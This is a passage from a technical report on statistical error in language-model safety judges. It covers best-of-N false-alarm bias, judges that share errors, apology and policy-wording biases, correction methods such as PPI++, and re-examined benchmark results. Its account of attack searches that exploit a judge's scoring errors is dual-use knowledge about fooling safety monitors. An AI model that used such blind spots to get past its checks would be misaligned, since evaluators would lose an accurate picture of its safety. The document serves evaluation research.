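This systematic error does not cancel when evaluators compare two attacks with the same judge, because its size depends on the number of attempts. An attack with 100 attempts can appear to beat an attack with a single attempt by 62 percentage points even if neither attack ever succeeded.

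The formula assumes that f is the same for every request. If the judge flags every response to 1% of the requests and none to the rest, taking the best of 100 attempts still gives a false success rate of 1%. For a given average f, variation between requests makes the bias smaller than the formula suggests. Attacks that use the judge's score to guide their search can make the bias larger, since the search may find text that the judge wrongly flags. In the coin-flip audit, human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the attacks progressed, which fits this explanation. But the filter had already removed most refusals from the early stages, so the labels are a poor test of how much an attack achieves.

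Human checking need not take much work, even with many attempts per request. With 100 requests, there are at most 100 apparent successes, and a person can start by reading one flagged response for each. If that response is safe, the person reads the next flagged response for that request.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A second judge guards against false alarms only if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. The coin-flip audit tested this by leaving out each of its four judges in turn and selecting the responses that the other three all got wrong. The left-out judges were right on only 17 to 30% of these responses, compared with 51 to 59% overall.

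This may be because certain responses mislead every judge, but a shared tendency to over-flag would produce much the same result. For example, if each judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 30% on the balanced set, and their errors are otherwise independent, a response that three judges get wrong is almost always a safe one that they flagged. The fourth judge will usually flag it too.

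| | Coin-flip audit | Independent judges with the same tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 51–59% | 55% |
| Accuracy where all three others were wrong | 17–30% | 31% |
| Accuracy where one of the three others was right | 34–45% | 39% |
| Responses that at most one judge labelled correctly | 35% | 34% |

Evaluators can estimate a common tendency from human labels and allow for it in the overall rate, using the methods in the next section. Errors tied to particular requests are harder to allow for, because their effect on the overall rate changes with the mix of requests.

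The audit's measure of agreement provides better evidence for errors of the second kind. If p is the share of judges that flag a response, the agreement score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict has an agreement score of 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and a tie 0. On several requests the average score was close to 1, yet the judges mostly contradicted the human labels. The independent judges in the table would average only 0.3 to 0.5. Near-unanimous disagreement with the labels across a whole request therefore suggests that something about the request misleads all the judges, or that the judges and annotators apply different thresholds.

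*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared mistakes on a much larger scale. It reports how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Overall agreement would be less informative, since two accurate models often agree just by being right.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
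|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. If 70% of mistaken models choose one option, 20% another and 10% the third, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 54% of the time. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on a second model to catch errors.

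After controlling for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, design and size, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. The regression predicts 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models. Strong models tend to fail on the hardest questions, where one wrong option may be especially convincing. If the answer key is wrong, two strong models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Choosing the most capable model from each company therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

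Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Suppose this judge answers 80% of questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60% correctly, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the weaker model appears to score 72%. Under similar assumptions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would appear to score 86%, so the gap between the two models would shrink from 30 points to 14. The researchers found this pattern in real data, and scores were inflated further for some models from the judge's own company.

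These results come from question answering rather than safety judging. The measure also does not work for safe-or-unsafe labels, because two judges who are both wrong about a response must have given it the same label. Evaluators can instead compare the rate at which both judges are wrong with the product of their individual error rates, separately for safe and unsafe responses.

### Apologies and other matters of style

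Models often apologise when they refuse, so a judge may treat an apology as a sign of safety even if the response then complies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 judge models and 2,303 pairs of responses. They added an apology to the start of a response and left the rest unchanged.

In one test, each judge compared a response with a copy that added only an apology, so it should have declared a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference of 97 points in the results table (98% in the text). GPT-4o preferred it by 83 points and Claude 3 Haiku by 67, while Command R preferred the version without an apology by 49 points. The effect on an ordinary evaluation is smaller than these figures, because here the apology was the only difference between the responses.

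The other test compared responses from two different models and added the apology to every response from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by more than 2 points with 9 of the 11 judges. If only one of two models habitually apologised, it would benefit on every response, and using the same judge for both would not cancel the effect.

The published results also show how much of each bias the judges share. For each bias, the table below gives the average shift in win rate across the 11 judges and the standard deviation between judges.

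| Change to the comparison | Average shift | Spread between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Apology added | +6.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Invented source added | −3.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Response shown first | −5.9 points | 14.6 points |

Averaging over many judges would reduce the spread but not the average shift. The average position effect could easily be due to chance, given how much the judges differ, but the apology effect is about three standard errors from zero. Longer wording and a closing offer of further help hardly changed win rates.

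Agreement with human annotators ranged from 62% to 71% and did not reliably predict which judges were robust to these changes. If most safe responses in a calibration set contain an apology, a judge that reacts only to apologies will look accurate. The judges in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but evaluators can repeat the experiment without new human labels.

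### Rewording the policy

Judges' verdicts also depend on the wording of the rules they apply. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges a written safety policy and records of AI agents' actions. They rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same scope, exceptions, strictness and other aspects of the original. The researchers then counted how many verdicts changed and subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the same prompt.

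| Judge | Changes between identical runs | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The paper gives 9.1% as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, but its results table lists 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when only the syntax changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model, showed no extra changes, so the problem may be smaller for stronger judges. The researchers also oversampled ambiguous cases. On clear cases alone, the four smaller judges showed between 2.7% and 6.5% extra changes.

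Weng and colleagues found that switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of judges' verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. That is several times the effect of most rewrites that kept the meaning the same, so their figures do not support their claim that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

When the researchers added irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes to the policy, 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts changed. Most changed from safe to unsafe, so they did not fully cancel out in the unsafe rate. An evaluator who copies a policy with its document header may therefore get a higher unsafe rate from the same responses.

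### Harm categories and languages

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judges on two groups of requests. One group asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, hiring and visas, and the other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses, and the researchers translated them from English into five languages.

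For the second group, Krippendorff's alpha for the safety label was 0.60 in English and ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. For advice and decisions, it was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, no better than chance. Raw agreement on advice was still 74% in English, because most judges called most responses safe. The French and Farsi results for advice are identical on all six criteria, so one row is probably a copying error.

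One dissenting judge could account for much of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. If it flagged 70% of the responses and the other five judges flagged 2.5% each, independently, pairs of judges would agree 74% of the time, which matches the published figure. In a majority vote, the other judges would then outvote Haiku. Whether that is the right outcome depends on the policy the evaluation is meant to apply, and the study has no human labels that could resolve the question.

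Language can also change a single judge's verdict. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too. GPT-4o mini gave every advice response the same safety label in all six languages, but it had also written those responses, so its consistency may reflect leniency towards its own output.

### What a panel of judges can correct

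Panels work best against errors that differ from judge to judge. *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that combines seven safety test sets, found that some models systematically over-flag and others under-flag, and that these tendencies were stable across random seeds and when any one test set was left out. Combining judges with opposite tendencies can therefore cancel much of the bias. Weng and colleagues found that policy rewrites changed different verdicts for different judges. For any two judges, both verdicts changed in less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. That share would be about 5% for two independent judges that each changed 10% of their verdicts, so the errors were not always fully independent, but a panel would outvote many of them.

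Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels of judges that decided by majority vote, and all three agreed with human annotators about as well as the best single judges. The most robust panel consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose partly because their position biases pointed in opposite directions. It remained sensitive to apologies, which had raised the win rate with each of the three judges. The researchers also chose and tested this panel using the same results, so it may do less well on new data. These findings are consistent with the crossed experiments, in which adding judges improved precision.

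A majority vote can make a shared error worse. With the error rates from the earlier table, one judge wrongly flags 70% of the safe responses, while a majority vote of three such judges, erring independently, would wrongly flag 78%. The vote would also catch 90% of unsafe responses instead of 80%, so accuracy on a balanced set would rise only from 55% to 56%. The coin-flip audit likewise found no clear relation between human ratings and the average score of several judges.

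A panel is still the better choice when its members have different biases and the extra calls are affordable. Evaluators should choose members whose errors are known to differ, not just members with different brand names, and test the panel's combined verdict against human labels. They also need to check some unanimous verdicts, because reviewing only split decisions would miss the errors that all members share. Suppose a panel agrees on 900 of 1,000 responses, and people review the 100 split decisions plus a random 100 of the unanimous ones. If 4 of those unanimous labels are wrong, the panel has probably mislabelled about 36 of the 900, with a 95% interval from roughly 14 to 89.

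## Tests of methods that correct for judge error

When all the judges on a panel share an error, evaluators can estimate it from human labels and subtract it. The methods differ in which responses people must label and what evaluators must assume about the judge.

### What each method assumes

According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues proposed using the Rogan–Gladen formula for language-model judges. Its main advantage is that the calibration set can come from another model and contain any mix of safe and unsafe responses. This works only if the judge's verdict depends solely on whether the response is actually unsafe.

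Prediction-powered inference (PPI) assumes nothing about how the judge errs, but people must label a random sample of the tested model's own responses. The refined version, PPI++, estimates the unsafe rate as

h + λ(p_test − p_cal)

Here h is the share of the sample that people labelled unsafe, p_cal is the share of that sample that the judge flagged, and p_test is the share of the responses without human labels that it flagged. Suppose people find 8.8% of the sample unsafe, while the judge flags 10.8% of the sample and 12.8% of the other responses. The sample was probably a little safer than average, so the estimate should be higher than 8.8%. With λ = 0.5, it is 9.8%.

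The weight λ determines how much the judge counts. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI. PPI++ uses the value with the smallest variance. For m responses with human labels and n without, a true unsafe rate θ and a flagged share p, this is

λ = n/(n + m) × Jθ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

If the judge's labels carry no information, J and λ are both zero.

Maximum likelihood is a third approach. It looks for the unsafe rate θ, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f (one minus the specificity) that make the observed labels most probable, by maximising

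n₁₁ log(θs) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + k₁ log p + k₀ log(1 − p)

with p = θs + (1 − θ)f. The four n's count the responses with human labels. For example, n₁₀ is the number that people labelled unsafe and the judge labelled safe. The k's count the judge's unsafe and safe labels on the other responses. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add bounds on s and f, which stop the estimate from drifting to implausible error rates when human labels are scarce.

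| Method | Responses that people label | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Safe and unsafe ones in any proportion, from any model | Same sensitivity and specificity on the tested model |
| PPI++ | Random sample from the tested model | None |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | Random sample from the tested model | True error rates lie within the bounds |

### What 250 human labels can achieve

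The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points, calculated from the variance formulas in these two papers. It assumes that the true unsafe rate is 10%, people label a random sample of 250 responses, and the judge labels those 250 and another 1,000. The stronger judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the weaker one has 60% and 70%.

| Method | Stronger judge, J = 0.75 | Weaker judge, J = 0.30 |
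|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 2.7 | 23 |
| Human labels alone | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 | 11 |
| Original PPI | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| PPI++ | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Maximum likelihood, judge's error rates known exactly | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the unsafe rate directly. There is little reason to use it when the labels come from a random sample of the tested model's outputs. Maximum likelihood without bounds has the same error as PPI++ in large samples.

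Even PPI++ gains only a limited amount from the judge. With unlimited judge labels, it makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. This limit is about 1.9 for the stronger judge and 1.04 for the weaker one.

The last row of the table shows how much evaluators could gain from knowing the judge's error rates exactly. They have only bounds, which may be wrong. If they set the stronger judge's false-positive rate at 7% when it is really 5%, the estimated unsafe rate falls by about 1.6 points. Overstating the sensitivity by the same two points lowers the estimate by only 0.2 points, because there are nine times as many safe responses as unsafe ones. Collecting more responses does not remove the bias from either mistake.

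Shen and colleagues reduce the risk by setting the bounds to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. For example, if the judge flags 11 of 225 safe responses, the false-positive rate may vary between roughly 4% and 7%. These intervals will often miss the true rate, but they narrow as labels are added.

The tests used toxic comments and unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an older open model. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly the benefit of 10% more human labels. A version that groups the responses by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. The mathematical analysis covers only fixed error rates, not bounds estimated from the same data, so the evidence for the estimated bounds is experimental.

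### Why errors grow as 1/J

Rearranged, the earlier formula for the share of flagged responses is

p = θJ + (1 − specificity)

If the true rate θ rises by one point, the flagged share rises by only J points. The Rogan–Gladen formula reverses this by dividing by J, which also magnifies any error in the flagged share. A one-point error becomes 1.3 points at J = 0.75, 3.3 points at J = 0.3 and 10 points at J = 0.1. The variance grows as 1/J².

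When two models share a calibration, the specificity cancels, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. At J = 0.3, a raw difference of 5 points becomes 16.7 points. An uncertainty of 0.05 in J then adds about 2.8 points to the standard error of the difference.

PPI++ avoids the division only when the labels come from the tested model. In the earlier Monte Carlo example, the calibration set had 50 unsafe and 200 safe responses, so h was 20%. The judge flagged 22% of the calibration set and 8% of the test responses. Original PPI would give 20 + (8 − 22) = 6%, which is wrong because the calibration set is not a random sample of the test responses. Setting λ to 1/J, or 1.18, gives 3.5%, the Rogan–Gladen result. James Fiedler proves in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that any method of this form needs λ = 1/J when it reuses one model's calibration for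 another, so PPI++ then becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

### Reusing a calibration for another model

Companies have an obvious reason to reuse calibrations, since every new model would otherwise need new human labels. But the judge's error rates may differ between models, as the audits of judges showed. If evaluators correct a new model's score with error rates from an old one, the result has a bias of

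[θ(s_new − s_old) + (1 − θ)(c_old − c_new)] / J_old

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and θ is the new model's true unsafe rate.

Suppose both models have a true unsafe rate of 10%. The judge's sensitivity is 80% on both, but its specificity is 95% on the old model and 92% on the new one.

| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
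| Raw judge score | 12.5% | 15.2% | 2.7 points |
| Corrected with the old model's error rates | 10.0% | 13.6% | 3.6 points |

The correction brings both rates closer to their true values but makes the difference between them less accurate. An evaluator could reasonably use it to estimate a single rate, but using it to compare the two models could mislead them about which is safer.

Fiedler simulated such comparisons with a true difference of 5 points in accuracy. He set J at 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest gap in J, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. For instance, if the two accuracies are 70% and 75% and sensitivity equals specificity, the raw difference would be 9 points and the shared correction would raise it to 30. PPI++ with labels from each model kept coverage close to 95%. The simulation favoured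 PPI++ because the calibration and test responses came from the same distribution.

### Biology and mathematics questions

Fiedler also tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. He used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared correction, he estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied those rates to both models, as a company might when it compares a new model with an old one.

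The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
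| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error in the difference, from 17.5 points to 37.8. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, mainly because the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's. The judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers overall. Correcting that figure with Qwen's error rates gave an accuracy of 24%, but Gemma's true accuracy was 77%.

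Separate Rogan–Gladen calibrations removed the false certainty but produced an interval more than 100 points wide. They also required twice as many human labels as either the shared correction or the PPI++ result in the table.

PPI++ found the right sign but overstated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true difference. Fiedler links this failure to the judge's poor quality, but a more likely cause is that the third of the questions used for calibration happened to favour Gemma. For Gemma, λ was below 0.1, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the answer key for those questions. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similar PPI++ result of +13.7, but this is not independent confirmation because the questions were divided in the same way. Repeating the experiment with other random divisions would show whether chance was the cause.

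The mathematics result is more worrying because the warning signs were weaker. Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between them. Here J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, when the two were practically tied.

Evaluators should compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately between models, because J adds the two together and checking only the difference in J can miss the problem. If a judge's sensitivity is 5 points higher on the new model and its specificity is 5 points lower, J stays the same, but both changes raise the corrected rate, giving a total bias of 6.7 points at J = 0.75. In mathematics, with Gemma 4 31B as judge, J differed by only 0.03 between the models, but the judge's sensitivity was 4 points lower for Gemma 3 and its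 specificity 1 point higher. By the bias formula, this lowers Gemma 3's corrected accuracy by about 5 points.

Fiedler's appendix adds law and engineering. Across the four subjects and two judges, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw scores were in all eight comparisons. PPI++ with the same number of labels was closer than the raw scores in six, and its interval contained the true difference in seven. In the two comparisons where PPI++ was not closer, the raw scores were almost exactly right because the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel.

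These results are strong evidence against sharing a calibration in close comparisons. The true differences were all below 5 points, so the correction had little to restore. If one model were 30 points better than the other, dividing by J could help. The experiment also used exam answers and judges with a fairly low J, so it does not show how large the errors would be in a safety evaluation.

### Successive versions of coding agents

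Developers face a similar problem when they decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the last. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared 20 pairs of successive configurations of a coding agent on 250 software problems. Three language models judged the code. Li used the results of the software's tests as the reference, although such tests are also imperfect.

The judges' raw scores had a comparison error of 3.8 points. Correcting the new version with error rates from the old one raised this error to 19.5 points. Part of the increase is random, because the formula also divides sampling errors in the calibration by J. But in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, Li found a detectable error that came from the judge treating the versions differently. Judges accepted more of the failed solutions when the agent was more capable, perhaps because better agents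 write more convincing wrong code. A calibration from an older version would then understate how often the judge accepts failed solutions.

PPI-style correction with fresh labels avoids this bias, but in Li's data it made the interval only 5% narrower at 80 labelled tasks. That is about the benefit of nine extra tasks. Judges help less with a difference than with a single rate because two versions usually succeed and fail on the same tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions, Li shows that

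gain for the difference = gain for one rate × (1 − r)/(1 − r_e)

where r is the correlation between the versions' true outcomes and r_e the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Suppose the judge's labels double the effective number of human labels for one rate, a gain of 100%. With r = 0.7 and r_e = 0.2, the gain for the difference is only 37.5%.

A judge's average error rates can differ between agents even if it favours none of them. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, assume a judge that treats identical work identically but makes more errors on some kinds of task record, such as long ones. Its average error rates are therefore different for an agent that produces more of those records. In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, they gave the Rogan–Gladen correction the exact average error rates from the calibration data.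 Its bias still reached 24.5 points, its intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. They built the benchmark around this problem, so these results don't show how badly the correction usually fails.

Estimating separate error rates for each kind of record helps, but it requires many labels. In a second simulation, with 48 kinds of record, a calibration set of 600 records had enough labels only for kinds that made up 21% of the tested agent's work. A set of 4,800 records had enough for kinds that made up 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. When people checked a random 12% of the agent's own records, the error stayed at about 2 points.

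For such checks, Ameur and colleagues use a method related to PPI++ that lets records have different chances of selection. It starts with a predicted label for every record. When a person checks a record, the method divides the prediction's error by that record's chance of selection and adds the result to the total, so an error on a record with a 10% chance counts ten times. Evaluators can check doubtful records more often without biasing the estimate, provided that every record has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

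Evaluators should also decide in advance when to stop an audit. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 records. The interval contained the true value at every step in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

### Rare harms

As with rare diseases, the false-positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity when harm is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This is content from users, not from language models, but a language model labels it and the arithmetic is the same. With a small true rate θ, false-positive rate f and sensitivity s, the relative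 bias of the raw score is approximately

f/θ − (1 − s + f)

Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The raw score is then 90% too high, and about half the flagged responses are safe. If the sensitivity were 50%, the raw score would still be 50% too high.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct this in principle, but evaluators need a very precise estimate of f. People would have to check about 31,000 safe responses to reduce that estimate's contribution to the standard error to a fifth of the true rate. If they checked 1,000, they would expect to see one false positive, and there is a 37% chance that they would see none and make no correction for false positives. Dobi and colleagues therefore leave the published figure uncorrected while the estimated false-positive rate is below about a tenth of the measured rate, and they monitor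 the labels for changes. That rule is practical for following a trend, but in a check against a limit, a false-positive rate just under a tenth of the measured rate could still inflate the score by about 10%.

PPI++ gains little from a judge in such cases. At an unsafe rate of 10%, the stronger judge in the earlier table can make each human label worth up to 1.9 labels. At 1%, the same judge makes each human label worth at most 1.11 labels, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

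Evaluators can do better by choosing carefully which responses people read. If the judge with a 0.1% false-positive rate labels 100,000 responses, it flags about 190. One person can read all of them and remove the 100 or so false alarms, leaving about 90 real cases. The harm that the judge missed is harder to measure. If people read 3,000 of the unflagged responses and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the missed harm is still 0.1% of responses, as large as the true rate.

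Pinterest selects content with a high risk score more often and then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, this made the interval about 46% narrower. Relying too heavily on the risk score made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

### A judge that flags nothing

If a judge flags no responses, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. No correction that starts from the number of flags could have recovered those defects. PPI++ would have returned the rate in the human labels.

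In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not those notes. The case is therefore better evidence of the need to test the whole evaluation system than of the limits of language-model judges.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a measured rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. Those data can come from other responses if they establish the judge's sensitivity. Suppose a judge reliably catches 80% of unsafe responses and flags none in a sample of 1,000 responses. The flagged share is then below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the unsafe rate is below about 0.4%. In the ordering agent's case, the check had caught none of the 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero and no such limit could be set.

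### When to use a correction

A correction helps most when the claim is about one model's rate, the judge has a high J, harm is not too rare, and people have labelled a random sample of that model's responses. Under the conditions in the earlier table, PPI++ with the stronger judge makes 250 human labels as informative as about 400.

With a weak judge or a very small calibration set, a correction may do little except widen the interval. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied a separate Rogan–Gladen correction to each side of a comparison and found that 48 calibration cases per side were too few for a precise result. If the calibration cases are a random sample of the tested model's outputs, the human labels alone may give a narrower interval than the correction does. If they come from another source, adding more will narrow the interval, but evaluators still have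 to assume that the judge's error rates carry over to the tested model.

A correction is most likely to mislead when evaluators reuse it to compare two similar models. They can test whether the judge's error rates differ between the models, but an 80% chance of detecting the fall in specificity from 95% to 92% in the earlier example would require about 1,050 labeled safe responses from each model. Labeling a random sample of about 1,170 of the new model's responses, enough to include that many safe ones, would already give its unsafe rate with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, without any judge.

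If nobody can label the new model's responses, evaluators can add the possible change in error rates to the Monte Carlo simulation as another input. In the same example, a standard deviation of 2 points for the change in specificity contributes 2.4 points to the standard error of the corrected rate.

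## Published safety and capability results, re-examined

Readers of a published result usually see a score and perhaps an interval, and the interval covers only the errors that the evaluators chose to include. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance from prompt wording, temperature or their interactions. What the intervals do cover varies a great deal:

| Published result | What the interval includes |
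|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Tau-bench | No interval |
| OpenAI's system cards, MLE-bench, PaperBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Repeated attempts at the same tasks |
| AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena | Choice of items |
| METR's time horizons | Choice of tasks and repeated attempts |

A system card is a developer's account of a new model's tests and risks. In the GPT-5 card (2025), which Messing quotes, OpenAI says it resamples the model's attempts at each problem and admits that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

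*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed third half the time and had six attempts at each task, a confidence interval based only on the variation between repeated attempts would be about 3.6 times too narrow for a claim about tasks of this kind in general, though it would be correct for a claim about those particular tasks.

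Launch announcements can also compare scores from different sets of tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. Those nine are 7.4% of the test, so Fable's score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 7.4-point range, which is wider than the lead. Sampling error may also be larger than the lead. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points and the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±6.5 points.

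Some conclusions in system cards come from very few tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to assess whether it would dramatically speed up AI research, and Anthropic included METR's summary in the model's card. METR called the evaluation preliminary. With five tasks, even the estimated spread between tasks is uncertain by about 36%.

### From task lengths to a time horizon

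METR's best-known metric is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. Evaluators use the horizon to judge how much a model could do without human help, which helps them assess the risk of dangerous autonomy.

The test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve to the success rates:

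p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR weights each task in a family of k tasks by 1/√k, so that large families do not dominate.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On this curve, doubling task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%, so an error of 10 percentage points in a success rate near 50% changes the horizon by about a factor of two. Time horizons therefore have wide intervals even when the success rates are fairly precise.

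METR calculates the intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within families, then attempts. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. The new interval for Claude Opus 4.5 still ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

In March, METR (2026) explained that a penalty on steep curves had mistakenly made all the fits slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would move the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 136 and 583 minutes, which mostly overlaps the old interval, so the mistake was small compared with sampling error. With ten times as many tasks, however, a 20% reduction would have been about two standard errors.

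METR also compared the fix with other choices that affect the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Public tasks left out | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | Partly |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | No |

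Most of these changes lower the horizon, so they would not cancel if several applied at once. One of METR's checks shows how the shape of the curve can distort the result. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model occasionally fails very easy tasks. The curve can account for those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

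The human times are noisy because METR often has only a few successful attempts per task, or only an expert's estimate. METR's analysis found that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which raises the estimated horizons of the strongest models.

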